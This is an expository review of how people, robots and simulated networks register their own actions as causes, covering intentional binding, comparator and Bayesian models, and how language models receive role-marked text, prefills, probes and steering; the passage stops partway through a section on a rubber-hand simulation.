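# Computational models of the sense of agency, and how AI agents attribute outcomes to themselves

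## Sense of agency in people, and how a language model receives text

People have a sense of agency when they register that their own action caused an event. Someone who flips a switch and sees a lamp come on registers, usually without thinking about it, that they turned it on. If the lamp later comes on by itself, they don't register it as their own doing. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how the brain tells these cases apart. Engineers have built computational versions of this ability into robots and learning programs, so that the machines can distinguish effects they caused from those with other causes.

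Language models bring a complication because they act mostly on instructions. A model that manages files on a user's computer, for example, takes many instructed actions, meaning actions that a user, an operator or another authority told it to take. It occasionally takes a self-initiated action, which no instruction in the context specifies, though training and circumstances still shape it. People who act under orders appear to register the results less strongly as theirs than people who choose freely, even when they press the same key with the same effect. Whether anything inside a language model plays a similar role is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terms from both fields.

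The definition doesn't require any feeling. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, speak of "the registration that I am the initiator of my actions". They point out that even crickets, which probably have no concepts, distinguish sensory events they produce from those that come from outside. A program could also make this distinction.

### Feeling, judgement and some neighbours

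Synofzik and colleagues divide the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency automatically registers whether one is the agent and requires no concepts or reflection. The judgement of agency is a belief about who initiated the event. It usually builds on the feeling, but it also takes in context, background beliefs and social norms. A person who hears a glass break and knows that nobody else is in the room can conclude "that must have been me" without having had a feeling of agency. In turn, beliefs about a situation can change the motor system's predictions.

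Most researchers accept the division in theory, but experiments on how the levels interact were slow to appear. The review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* could cite only one, which found that the levels can diverge.

The distinction matters for measurement because asking "did you do that?" collects a judgement, and people have reasons to adjust their answers, for instance to escape blame. Researchers who study language models will face the same difficulty, because a model's verbal reports are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

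Both levels are distinct from causing an event. People can cause an event without sensing that they did, and can sense that they caused an event when they did not. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome watch their own hand grasp things and experience the movement as not theirs. A pedestrian who presses a dead button just before the traffic light changes may well sense that they caused the change. Responsibility is distinct from both causation and the sense of agency. Other people or a court assign it, and a driver who never noticed clipping a cyclist can still be held responsible.

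Explicit questions about agency can also measure different judgements. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes judgements of having caused something from judgements of control and of responsibility. It gives the example of a person on an unfamiliar bicycle who knows they are making it wobble but feels very little control over it.

*Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* defines body ownership as the experience of one's body as belonging to oneself. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the arm still feels like the patient's own, but the movement does not. The phrase "reduced ownership", used below in a sense unrelated to bodies, means registering an action or outcome less strongly as one's own while one's causal part in it is unchanged.

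### Intentional binding and action under orders

The most common way to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it uses their perception of time. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people watch a rotating clock hand and press a key whenever they liked. A tone followed a quarter of a second later. In some blocks the participants reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key, and in others where it had been when they heard the tone. They placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in blocks that had only a key press or only a tone. This is known as intentional binding, where the interval between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it would without the voluntary action.

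A cheaper procedure drops the clock and asks people to estimate the interval in milliseconds. Binding is then a difference between two estimates:

binding = estimate after a baseline event − estimate after a voluntary action

The baseline is often a passive movement, in which the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down on the key. Suppose the true interval is 500 milliseconds, and people estimate 480 after a passive press and 430 after a voluntary one. The binding is the difference between the two estimates, 50 milliseconds. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, insist on this subtraction because people overestimate or underestimate short intervals anyway, so the raw error, here 70 milliseconds, is a poor measure of agency.

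*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) used interval estimates to examine the excuse of "only obeying orders". Two women who did not know each other sat face to face, and one of them, the agent, could press a key that earned her five pence. In one group the money came from her partner, and in the other the partner received a painful electric shock. The agent either decided for herself on each trial or followed the orders of an experimenter standing next to her. A tone followed the key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. Agents estimated this interval at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 milliseconds when they followed orders. In a second experiment, with 20 participants and only shocks, the estimates were 366 and 424.5 milliseconds.

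The estimates under orders did not differ measurably from those in the passive condition. Whether the order was to harm or to refrain also made no difference, so the effect came from taking orders rather than from doing harm. Explicit ratings of responsibility were also lower under orders. In the second experiment, participants rated their own responsibility at about 87% when they chose and 35% when they obeyed. One weakness is that the free-choice block in the first experiment always came before the coercive one, so drift over a long session could have affected the comparison. Still, this is the clearest human model of reduced ownership, because participants caused the outcome with the same finger movement whether they chose or obeyed.

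*Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) again found reduced binding under orders, and found it reduced in the people who gave the orders as well. In the 2021 study, however, orders made no average difference to binding for the 25 agents who did the task inside a brain scanner (74.0 milliseconds under orders and 72.6 under free choice, as the study scores it). Their ratings of responsibility still dropped under orders, from 855 to 316 on the study's arbitrary scale. Orders therefore seem to lower judged responsibility reliably, but their effect on binding seems to depend on conditions that nobody has fully identified.

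Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency or only the expectation that one event causes another. Synofzik and colleagues interpret several studies as suggesting that binding reflects causality in general, and Kong and colleagues found no more binding for voluntary key presses than for passive ones in their virtual-reality data. But *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that binding was stronger for more voluntary actions.

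### People who give instructions to a computer

The Caspar experiments mostly concern the person who obeys. In everyday computer use, the human gives the instructions. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) examines how people register the result.

The first study, run online with 36 participants, used a long chain of events. The participant pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants underestimated the interval from key press to beep and overestimated the interval from voice to movement. Their error for the interval from beep to voice fell between the two. The chain was artificial, and participants had no reason to care where the square moved.

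The second study, with 50 participants, turned the task into a game in which a ghost-like character moved left or right and collected or lost ten points. This version had no beep. The computer spoke a command 300 to 700 milliseconds after the key press, and the character moved 200 to 600 milliseconds after that. In the specific condition, the participant pressed the left or right arrow key and the computer repeated that direction aloud. In the general condition, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each trial, the participant estimated one of the two intervals. After every 18 trials, they also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character to move.

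People estimated the interval from key press to spoken command as 41.9 milliseconds shorter than expected from its true length (p = .006). They estimated the interval from spoken command to movement as 30.6 milliseconds longer than expected, which falls just short of significance (p = .059). Whether the command was specific or general made no detectable difference to either estimate. In the ratings, however, people who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, while people who had only pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not. Didion and colleagues conclude that people who instruct a computer feel agency for its first response but not for the final outcome, yet judge the outcome to be theirs if their command specified it.

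The finding about judgement seems solid, but the one about feeling needs more caution than the paper gives it. There was no passive baseline, so by the standard of Kong and colleagues the numbers are estimation errors rather than binding. The analysis also used the residuals from a regression that removed the effect of interval length. Residuals average roughly zero over a whole data set by construction, so a negative value for one interval more or less forces a positive value for the other, though the raw errors in the first study did show a similar pattern. Participants also never estimated the interval from the key press to the movement, which would link their own action to the final outcome; the interval they did estimate runs between two things the computer did.

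The comparison between specific and general commands still holds despite these objections, because the intervals are the same and only the participant's choice differs. Choice changed the judgement a great deal but not the time estimates. Judgement therefore changed without any visible change in feeling, though with 47 people in the analysis, a small effect on the estimates could have been missed. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* gives another reason for caution. Its participants showed much the same binding with a human partner as with a computer, which the paper explains mainly by how predictable the effect was.

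### One stream of text

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a model trained for chat continues a sequence of tokens in the same way as one without that training.

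The application stores a conversation as a list of messages, and in the scheme Hugging Face describes, each message has a role and content. A chat template turns the list into the one long sequence that the model receives, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. The text between two markers is a turn. The system turn usually comes first and holds directions on how the model should behave. A user turn holds what the user wrote, an assistant turn holds the model's output, and a tool turn holds what a program returned after the model called it. OpenAI's Harmony format also has a developer role, for instructions from whoever built the application. The markers differ between model families, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists them for each model because its experiments put identical text into different roles.

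In an invented transcript, the system turn reads "You look after the files of a small office and can run commands," and the user turn reads "Delete the folder of old drafts." In the assistant turn, the model writes a command to delete the folder. Software outside the model runs the command and puts the output, "41 files deleted", into a tool turn. The model then writes in a final assistant turn, "I deleted the old drafts, 41 files in all."

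The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Its own command comes back as input in the same form as the user's request, and the deletion appears only as three words in a tool turn. Only the markers show who wrote what, and they are tokens like any others, so whoever controls the software can put any text under any role.

A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. For example, a developer might open the last assistant turn with the words "I deleted the old drafts and, to save space, the payroll folder". The model may then continue the account or correct it, and an experimenter can learn something from either response. Developers also use prefills for routine purposes, such as making an answer begin in a fixed format.

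Text is on-policy for a model if that model generated it, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, such as a user, a web page or another model. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and here the actions are tokens.) The same text can be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then ran every model on all the answers, so each answer was on-policy for one model and off-policy for the other four.

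### Activations, probes and steering

A model processes the incoming tokens through a series of layers to predict the next one. The largest model that Asvin G. and Lindsey used has 80 layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are called the model's activations, or hidden states. If the model represents whether a user ordered the deletion or the model chose it without being told to, that information must be in the activations.

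A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. To build one for the office example, they would collect many transcripts in which the user asked for the deletion and many in which the model deleted something unasked, and record the list of numbers h at a chosen layer and token. They would then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

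comes out near 1 for the ordered deletions and near 0 for the others. Here w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also sorts transcripts it has never met, the activations contain information that goes with the property. Possibly not the information one hoped for. The ordered transcripts all have the word "delete" in a user turn, and a probe that has picked up on that word would score just as well.

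Steering tests whether a direction in the activations does anything. The researcher takes a direction v, for example the average activation in ordered cases minus the average in unordered ones, and adds it while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the model then starts to describe its unprompted deletions as something the user wanted, the direction causally affects how the model attributes those deletions.

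A successful probe does not guarantee that steering will work. Asvin G. and Lindsey could easily read a chat model's uncertainty about its next token from its activations while it processed its own text, but pushing the activations along that representation hardly changed the uncertainty. They could also read a related representation, of how surprising the latest token was given the model's earlier predictions, and pushing the activations along that one did change the uncertainty. A finding that a probe can distinguish instructed from self-initiated actions is therefore much less informative without a steering result.

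A language model's activations depend on the tokens in the stream and not on who supplied them, which also limits how well the model can identify its own writing. If a developer's prefill matches, token for token, what the model would have written, the activations are the same as if the model had written it. A prefill that differs can be detectable, because the model's own predictions made those words unlikely. A person who presses a key has more evidence of authorship, because the brain has the motor command that produced the movement as well as the sight and sound of the result. The comparator model, the best-known account of the sense of agency, starts from that command.

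## The comparator model and the robots built on it

According to the comparator model, the sense of agency comes from the brain predicting what a movement will feel and look like, then comparing the prediction with what the senses deliver. Physiologists first proposed this comparison as a way to classify sensations as self-produced or external. As Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius recount in *A match does not make a sense* (2019), two papers from 1950, one by Roger Sperry and one by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, examined how motor signals help an animal monitor its movements. Around 2000, Chris Frith and others turned the comparison into a theory of how people come to experience themselves as agents, and roboticists later built on it.

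### From command to verdict

*The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) describes the model's parts. A movement begins with a goal, such as having a hand on a cup. An inverse model computes a motor command that should bring the hand there. The command goes to the muscles, while a copy of it, called the efference copy or corollary discharge, stays in the brain, where a forward model uses it to predict the sensory effect of the movement. As the hand moves, the eyes, skin and joints sense the actual effect. The comparator then measures the difference between the predicted and actual effects. A small difference produces a sense of agency, and a large one indicates that something else moved the hand.

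The prediction also helps perception. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes how a brain can cancel the predictable results of its own movements so that outside events stand out. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) recounts a 1999 experiment in which people moved one hand and two robotic arms reproduced the movement as a touch on the other palm. The less the touch matched the hand's movement in time or space, the more intense it felt.

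The model contains several comparisons that are easy to confuse. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) links the comparison of the desired state with the actual state to the sense of control, and the comparison of the predicted state with the actual state to self-attribution. If a darts player releases the dart too late and knows at once that it will miss, the dart lands where the player predicted but far from where they wanted it, so they threw it without being in control of the throw. If someone jogs the player's arm and the dart happens to hit the bullseye, the outcome matches the goal but not the prediction. A third comparison, between the desired state and the predicted one, lets a person start correcting a movement before any feedback arrives.

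### The error in three events

Call the efference copy c, the forward model g and the sensed effect s. The prediction and the error are then

ŝ = g(c)

e = s − ŝ

Sensors and muscles are noisy, so some error is normal even when nothing interferes. Dividing by σ, the usual size of the error, puts it on a common scale:

E = e² / σ²

Suppose a robot watches its own hand through a camera, and σ is 1 centimetre. The program attributes a movement to the robot whenever E is at most 4, meaning that the error is no more than twice its usual size.

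| Event | Predicted | Seen | E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves its hand and nothing interferes | 10 cm | 10.5 cm | 0.25 | self |
| The robot sends no command and someone pushes its hand | 0 cm | 6 cm | 36 | not self |
| The robot moves its hand and someone bumps it on the way | 10 cm | 7 cm | 9 | not self |

The robot classifies the bumped movement the same way as the push, although its own command produced most of the movement. The raw error of −3 centimetres is more informative, because the robot could in principle use it to work out that its command accounts for 10 centimetres and that something pushed back by 3. A program that keeps only "match" or "mismatch" discards this information. Raising the threshold to 9 would fix the bumped case, but the robot would then also attribute to itself any outside push of up to 3 centimetres.

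### A robot at a mirror

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) put a version of this mechanism into TIAGo, a wheeled humanoid robot with a seven-joint arm. The robot had to determine whether an arm it saw moving was its own, without using the arm's appearance.

The robot stood at a mirror and waved its hand left and right with random pauses. Software picked out the largest moving patch in the camera image. A small neural network, the forward model, predicted from the joint angles where the hand should appear. At first the network hadn't been trained with a mirror, so its predictions were far off and the robot didn't recognise itself. After about ten seconds of learning, the error fell and the robot began to accumulate evidence that the arm was its own.

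The program keeps a running total L of this evidence. For a single image coordinate, the update is

L ← L − ½(e²/σ² + ln σ² + ln 2π) + ln p(contingent)

The term with the bracket is the log probability of an error of size e if the forward model is right. The last term comes from a separate network trained beforehand on the robot's waving. This network takes the joint states and velocities and the directions of motion in the image, and estimates the probability that the motion depends on what the robot is doing. Lanillos and colleagues call the combination a double comparator because one part checks the size of the error and the other checks contingency over time. The program rescales the total to a number between 0 and 1 and smooths it, and any surprising movement lowers the number.

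In ten trials at each of ten positions at the mirror, the robot classed the arm as its own every time. It then faced a similar robot, which made the same movements at different moments, for the same number of trials. The first robot could learn nothing from what it saw, because the motion didn't depend on its own joints, and it never classed the other robot as itself. It also rejected a person who tried to copy its movements, because even small lags raised the error.

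The result is clean, but the robot faced an easy version of the problem. Only one thing moved in the image, the arm was always in view, and the robot made only two movements. Lanillos and colleagues also point out that the robot would mistake another arm for its own if the two moved in perfect synchrony. They add that people would feel agency in that situation too, which is a fair reply if the aim is to model people. This limitation also means that the robot detects whether movement correlates with its actions, not whether its actions caused the movement.

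Chen, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to pick out its own silhouette by matching it to its joint angles (*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, 2026). It chose correctly in 99.7% of real scenes with a person and 99.5% of simulated scenes with an identical robot. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, received the same images and joint angles and were right between 43% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the system uses joint angles and no motor commands. If someone bent the robot's arm, the angles and the silhouette would still match, so the system can identify the robot's body but can't tell whether the robot moved it.

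### A model that writes digits

*A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018) presents a single system designed to watch another's movements and make its own without confusing the two. The system exists only in simulation and learned from handwritten digits that one person recorded on a tablet, ten times each.

The system is a hierarchy. Its top level represents kinds of digit, and the level below it represents particular sequences of strokes. At the bottom, one part handles vision and another drives a simulated pen. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and adjusts when the prediction fails. To make the system write, the researchers mark one digit as intended, which raises the probability of that digit and its strokes throughout the hierarchy.

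While it writes, the system scores how well the strokes it sees match the intended ones in shape and in timing:

match = shape similarity × exp(−(t − t̂)² / 2w²)

Here t is the observed delay, t̂ the predicted delay and w the tolerance for errors in timing. The agency estimate a then moves part of the way towards the match score:

a(new) = a(old) + K(match − a(old))

K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current prediction error and precision at the level of stroke sequences. The estimate updates gradually, so a single bad stroke cannot erase it. The score also combines two of the comparisons described above, because the prediction comes from the intended sequence.

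In one simulation, the system wrote a 9 and saw what it wrote, and the agency estimate climbed quickly to a high value. In another, it wrote a 1 while the researchers showed it a 3. The estimate rose at first, because the two digits begin with similar strokes, and then stayed at about 0.2. Feedback from the pen was correct throughout, so the sight of the wrong digit kept the estimate low.

Kahl and Kopp describe their results as purely qualitative. The model is deterministic and they switched learning off, so repeating a run gives the same result. The intention comes from outside, and without the boost it provides, the system tended to switch to other digits partway through. They expect critics to say that the model does little more than tag an action, and reply that the tag will become useful once a larger system uses it to tell its own actions from a partner's.

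### Whether a match is enough

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues take this criticism further. They take the content of the sense of agency to be "my action caused this event". To represent that, an agent needs something like cause(a, e), meaning that action a caused event e, and mine(a), meaning that the action was its own. A comparator outputs only equal(prediction, observation), which contains no information about what caused the event or whose action it was. Some further step has to supply both.

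Someone who knows that the church bell rings at noon can predict it perfectly without feeling that they rang it. Defenders of the comparator can answer that the prediction has to come from an efference copy, and listening to a bell involves no motor command. This answer fails when an action regularly coincides with an event it doesn't cause. If the pedestrian with the dead button always presses it just before the light changes, they will learn a forward model in which pressing turns the light green, and every press will then produce a match.

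Clumsy actions are evidence against the comparator model, though not decisive evidence. In the model, a large prediction error weakens the sense of agency, yet someone who reaches for the salt and knocks over a glass rarely doubts that they did it. That confidence could come from the judgement of agency, while the feeling of agency might still be weaker than usual.

I find learning the most awkward case for the simple model.

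A baby learning to reach, or an adult using a new computer mouse, makes errors all the time. If every mismatch between prediction and outcome removed the sense of agency, people wouldn't feel like the author of any movement they were still learning. The forward model also learns from these errors, which it can do only if the brain already treats them as results of its own commands. The mirror robot therefore selects its training data with a contingency network, storing an observation only if the network rates the motion as likely to depend on the robot's actions, however large the prediction error is.

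The philosopher Philip Gerrans proposed in 2014 that the sense of agency arises from the process of reducing error, so it depends on whether E falls over time, not on its value at any moment. In the worked example, the bumped robot could push its hand from 7 to 9.5 centimetres, reducing E from 9 to 0.25. On Gerrans's account, a person who did this would have a sense of agency because of the correction. The account deals well with clumsy actions and learning. It also fits the observation that people are more aware of their agency when threading a needle than when walking down a corridor.

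The proposal has trouble explaining key presses, which are the standard way to produce intentional binding but are over too quickly for anyone to correct. Error can also fall without any action, as when someone gradually learns the timetable of the church bell. The proposal therefore has to count only reductions caused by the person's own corrections, which reintroduces the causal relation that a match alone leaves out.

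### The case for keeping the comparator

Carruthers defends the model mainly against a different objection, that people can have a sense of agency without any actual feedback to compare. The objection comes partly from an experiment in which people drew a straight line with a hidden hand while a screen showed the line veering off. They corrected for the deviation every time, but reported noticing it only when it reached about 15 degrees. They seemed unaware of what their hands were really doing, but still felt that they were drawing. Carruthers replies that the comparator needs a representation of the feedback, but the person doesn't have to be aware of it. The participants' motor systems must have represented the feedback, or they could not have corrected the line.

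Two patients known as I.W. and G.L. raise a similar problem. Both had lost touch and the sense of limb position, yet they feel that they control their bodies. They control their movements by watching them, which gives the comparator visual feedback. Movements they cannot see are therefore more informative. I.W. once told a story with his hands behind a screen and made 14 gestures in 20 seconds before announcing that he was starting to use his hands. G.L. watched a video of herself gesturing and reported that she had not felt in control of those movements. Both reports fit the comparator model, but they come from only two people and concern only gestures.

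Phantom limbs are harder to explain, because some people who have lost an arm feel that they can move it at will, even though a missing arm sends no feedback. Carruthers suggests that the brain produces false feedback. One patient who was touched on the cheek also felt a touch on his missing thumb, possibly because the brain areas for the face and hand are next to each other. This explains false touch, but Carruthers acknowledges that false feedback about position and movement still needs an explanation.

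Some evidence also supports the model. In a 1989 study by Frith and Done, people fired at targets with a joystick whose mapping kept changing, and they couldn't see the bullet for the first two seconds. Patients with delusions of alien control, who experience their actions as the work of someone else, made no more errors than other participants, but corrected fewer of them while the bullet was hidden. A fault in predicting the results of their own movements would explain both this and the delusion.

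Carruthers concedes that the comparator model needs adjusting case by case, with no principled way to tell in advance which version will apply. In the main rival model, from Synofzik and colleagues, the brain weighs several cues according to the situation. Carruthers thinks this model fits the awkward cases more naturally but may be impossible to refute, and so prefers the comparator model for now. More recent evidence makes that preference harder to accept. Forch and Hamker (2021), in *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self*, cite experiments in which making an action harder to select lowered the sense of agency, however predictable the outcome was. *Forced Yet Free* likewise treats the match between predicted and actual outcomes as one cue among several. Bayesian models, covered in the next section, give such cues explicit weights.

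Carruthers's defence is compatible with the criticism by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, because Carruthers mostly argues that the comparison is necessary for a sense of agency, while Zaadnoordijk and colleagues argue that it is not sufficient. One finding that Carruthers says would refute the model is a comparator that works normally without producing a sense of agency, and robots are the obvious place to look for one.

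### A comparator inside a machine

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues discuss a robot that learned to predict the noise of its own motors and to turn down its response to sounds it could predict. They ask how the robot would know that it had made those sounds. It might simply sort sounds into two groups that the researchers think of as "self" and "other". The researchers might have written those labels into the program, but the labels would not give the robot any idea of a cause. Or the robot might infer from the match between the predicted and actual sound that its own action had produced the sound. Only this inference could give it a sense of agency.

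By this standard, the mirror robot only sorts its observations into labelled categories. Its builders named one variable for the probability of "self", but the name makes no difference to how the program runs. The contingency network brings the robot closer to causal inference, but it still measures how well motion correlates with action. According to Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, to have a sense of agency, an artificial agent would need a model of itself and its surroundings, a way to represent the match between prediction and outcome in a form it can reason with, and the ability to infer causes. It would also have to represent the action as its own.

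This standard may be too strict for the feeling of agency. The crickets in Synofzik and colleagues' example distinguish their own sounds from other sounds without any concept of cause or self. If that is enough for a feeling of agency in the functional sense, a comparator whose output reliably guides what a robot does next should be enough too. It would not be enough for a judgement of agency, which requires a representation of who caused what.

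One way to test whether a baby or a robot has a causal model is to break the link between its actions and their effects. Researchers have long tied a ribbon from a baby's leg to a hanging mobile. When the baby kicks more, they take it as a sign that the baby knows it is moving the mobile. Simulations by Zaadnoordijk and others showed that a simpler mechanism could produce the same increase. In a follow-up with babies of three to four and a half months, they cut the connection and recorded brain activity. The group that showed a neural sign of surprise also moved more often for a while before slowing down, as if trying to get the effect back.

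Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, looked inside a very small neural network for a representation of its own activity. The network predicts a signal that its actions partly control. Ye measures what it gains from information about the action as

agency gain = error without knowledge of the action − error with it

A positive value means that the action helps predict what happens next. Ye then trained a probe to detect whether the network had acted within the last 50 steps. The probe detected only 12.3% of the cases in which the network had acted, although the network made good use of its actions in prediction. When Ye added a fading record of recent actions to the network's input, the detection rate rose to 56.5%.

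The low figure supports Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, because it shows that a system can allow for its own actions without keeping a readable record of having acted. The rise is less impressive, because the new input gives the network the information that the probe is meant to detect. The actions were also random, not chosen by the network. The probe therefore found something closer to a memory of recent activity than to a representation of "I did that".

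### What a robot can show about people

Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, argue that building a theory into a robot forces researchers to specify every part of it, and then tests whether those parts are sufficient to produce the behaviour. They say the mirror robot, for example, suggests that the original comparator needs an additional mechanism for contingency. The experiment doesn't establish this need, because Lanillos and colleagues report no runs without the contingency network, and the prediction error alone might have been enough for the task. They do show that the two mechanisms together are sufficient for recognising a waving arm under their conditions.

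Even if a robot recognised its own arm perfectly, people might do it in a different way. Forch and Hamker point out that most theories of the minimal self, meaning the immediate sense of self that needs no reflection, describe what the brain computes but not how. A roboticist therefore has to choose an algorithm, often a convenient one from machine learning, and many different algorithms can solve the same task. These algorithms may behave differently under time pressure, noise or limited memory, so the mistakes people make under such conditions are useful evidence about the mechanism. A robot that recognises its own arm well but never makes those mistakes is probably a poor model of a person.

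Robots also differ from people in their bodies. Prescott and colleagues note that most robots have little artificial skin and almost no sensing of their internal state, which some theories treat as the basis of selfhood. They leave open whether a robot could have subjective experience. Forch and Hamker warn that loose criteria for a minimal self would include ants, which combine vision with the sense of their own posture, act intentionally and learn.

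Their other worry is that researchers build a robot for one narrow task and then test it on the same task, so the results can hardly count against the theory. They suggest giving a robot a broad task in the real world and checking whether it starts to discount the effects of its own movements without being programmed to. If it did, researchers could vary the conditions and see whether the behaviour breaks down under the same conditions as it does in people.

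## Inferring one's own causal role from several cues

A comparator measures how well a prediction fits an event, but a good fit doesn't establish what caused the event. Bayesian models of agency therefore compare two explanations, "I caused it" and "something else did", using the prediction error, other cues such as timing, and the system's prior beliefs.

### Bayes' rule with two possible causes

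For a single cue, the rule is

P(self | e) = P(e | self) P(self) / [P(e | self) P(self) + P(e | other) P(other)]

Here e is the prediction error, "self" is the hypothesis that the system's own action caused the event, and "other" is the hypothesis that something else did. P(self) is the prior, the probability of "self" before the system considers the error, and P(other) is 1 − P(self). The likelihoods P(e | self) and P(e | other) measure how likely an error of that size is under each hypothesis. P(self | e) is the posterior, the probability of "self" given the error.

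Suppose a robot pushes a cup, and the cup ends up 1 centimetre from where the forward model predicted. If the robot moved the cup, errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 centimetre. If something else moved it, the distribution is also centred on zero but has a spread of 5. The likelihood of an error e under a spread σ is

exp(−e² / 2σ²) / (σ√2π)

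which comes to 0.242 for "self" and 0.078 for "other". With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.1210 / (0.1210 + 0.0391), or about 0.76. If the robot shares the table with several others that also move cups, a prior of 0.2 might be more reasonable, and the posterior is then 0.0484 / (0.0484 + 0.0626), or about 0.44. The prediction matched equally well in both cases, but the inferred agency fell from probable to slightly improbable. In comparator terms, the prior moves the threshold. With a prior of 0.5 the robot attributes the movement to itself for any error below about 1.8 centimetres, and with a prior of 0.2 only for errors below about 0.7.

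*Synthetic agency* (Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi, 2019) gives an everyday example. A boy fires a toy gun and misses, but the target falls anyway. His sense of agency is low if other children are shooting too, but if he is alone, he infers that he knocked the target over.

Further cues enter as further factors. If the cues are independent once the cause is fixed, the rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the error × likelihood ratio of the timing

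Suppose the cup moved just when the robot pushed, and this timing is twice as likely if the robot was the cause than if it wasn't. The prior of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, so the updated odds are 0.25 × 3.09 × 2, or about 1.55. The timing cue therefore raises the posterior from 0.44 to 0.61. People also use cues that arrive after the action. *Forced Yet Free* cites an experiment in which feedback about success or failure changed people's judgements of agency over nearly identical actions.

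### A Bayesian account of intentional binding

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) uses this kind of inference to explain intentional binding. It adapts a model of ventriloquism, in which the brain infers that a voice and a moving mouth have a common source, so the listener hears the voice coming from the mouth.

Their simulated observer receives two noisy signals, one at time τ_A for the key press and one at time τ_O for the tone. If the press caused the tone, the observer expects an interval of about μ = 230 milliseconds, with a spread σ_AO of only 10. If the two are unrelated, every interval is equally likely. The observer picks the most probable combination of cause and timing. Whenever it picks the press as the cause, it also moves both perceived times so that the interval comes closer to 230:

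shift of the press = (σ_A² / σ_tot²)(τ_O − τ_A − μ)

shift of the tone = −(σ_O² / σ_tot²)(τ_O − τ_A − μ)

The noise in the two signals is σ_A and σ_O, and σ_tot² is the sum of σ_A², σ_O² and σ_AO². The less reliable signal moves further.

In one condition of the 2002 experiment by Haggard and colleagues, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch before the tone. The twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were, and Haggard and colleagues concluded that binding needs an intention. Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model attributes the effect to delay instead. When each event occurred alone, people registered voluntary presses 6 milliseconds late on average, tones 15 late and twitches 83 late. They therefore sense an actual interval of 250 milliseconds as 259 after a press and 182 after a twitch. The model shifts both values towards 230, so the interval shrinks after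 a press and stretches after a twitch. It sets the prior probability that the movement caused the tone at 0.9 in both cases and gives intention no separate role.

The model fits the data less closely than this suggests. For an interval of average length, the formulas move a voluntary press 13 milliseconds later and its tone 16 earlier, whereas people shifted them by 15 and 46. The value of μ also had to lie between 182 and 259 to produce both effects, so the model can accommodate the reversal but does not predict it. In a second data set, where background noise made the tone harder to hear, Legaspi and Toyoizumi fitted a different prior to each noise level (0.9, 0.6 and 0.5). People may plausibly trust a causal link less when they can barely hear the effect, but fitting a new prior to each condition can hide much of the model's error. *Forced Yet Free* adds that not all observers follow a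 single Bayesian strategy. A stricter test would be to check the model's prediction that perceived intervals fall into two clusters, depending on whether the person thought the press caused the tone on that trial.

Legaspi and Toyoizumi also propose a measure of the feeling of agency, the confidence in the causal estimate. Their formula amounts to

confidence = P(cause | τ_A, τ_O) × σ_tot / (2π σ_A σ_O σ_AO)

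The first factor is the posterior probability that the movement caused the tone, and the second grows as the signals become more precise. In this model, the judgement of agency is the conclusion about whether there was a causal link. Even an unintended movement could produce a strong feeling of agency if the person sensed it precisely enough. RIKEN (2019), the researchers' own institute, quotes Legaspi as saying that "human intention is not strictly needed", and suggests testing the model in virtual reality, where experimenters can control the timing exactly.

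With the fitted values, a twitch forced by a magnet gets about 88% of the confidence of a voluntary press, again for an interval of average length. The figure is high because the model only infers whether the movement caused the tone, and the movement's origin affects only noise and delay. In the notation of Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, the model supplies cause(a, e) but lacks mine(a).

### Illusory agency over a simulated mass

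A prior that helps in one setting can mislead in another. *The Effect of Prior Knowledge on the Sense of Agency* (Tan, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, demonstrates this with a simulation of the moving rubber-hand illusion. In the human experiment, people move a finger of their own hidden hand while a visible rubber hand moves with it, and they come to feel that they control the rubber hand. The illusion weakens considerably if the rubber hand lags by half a second.

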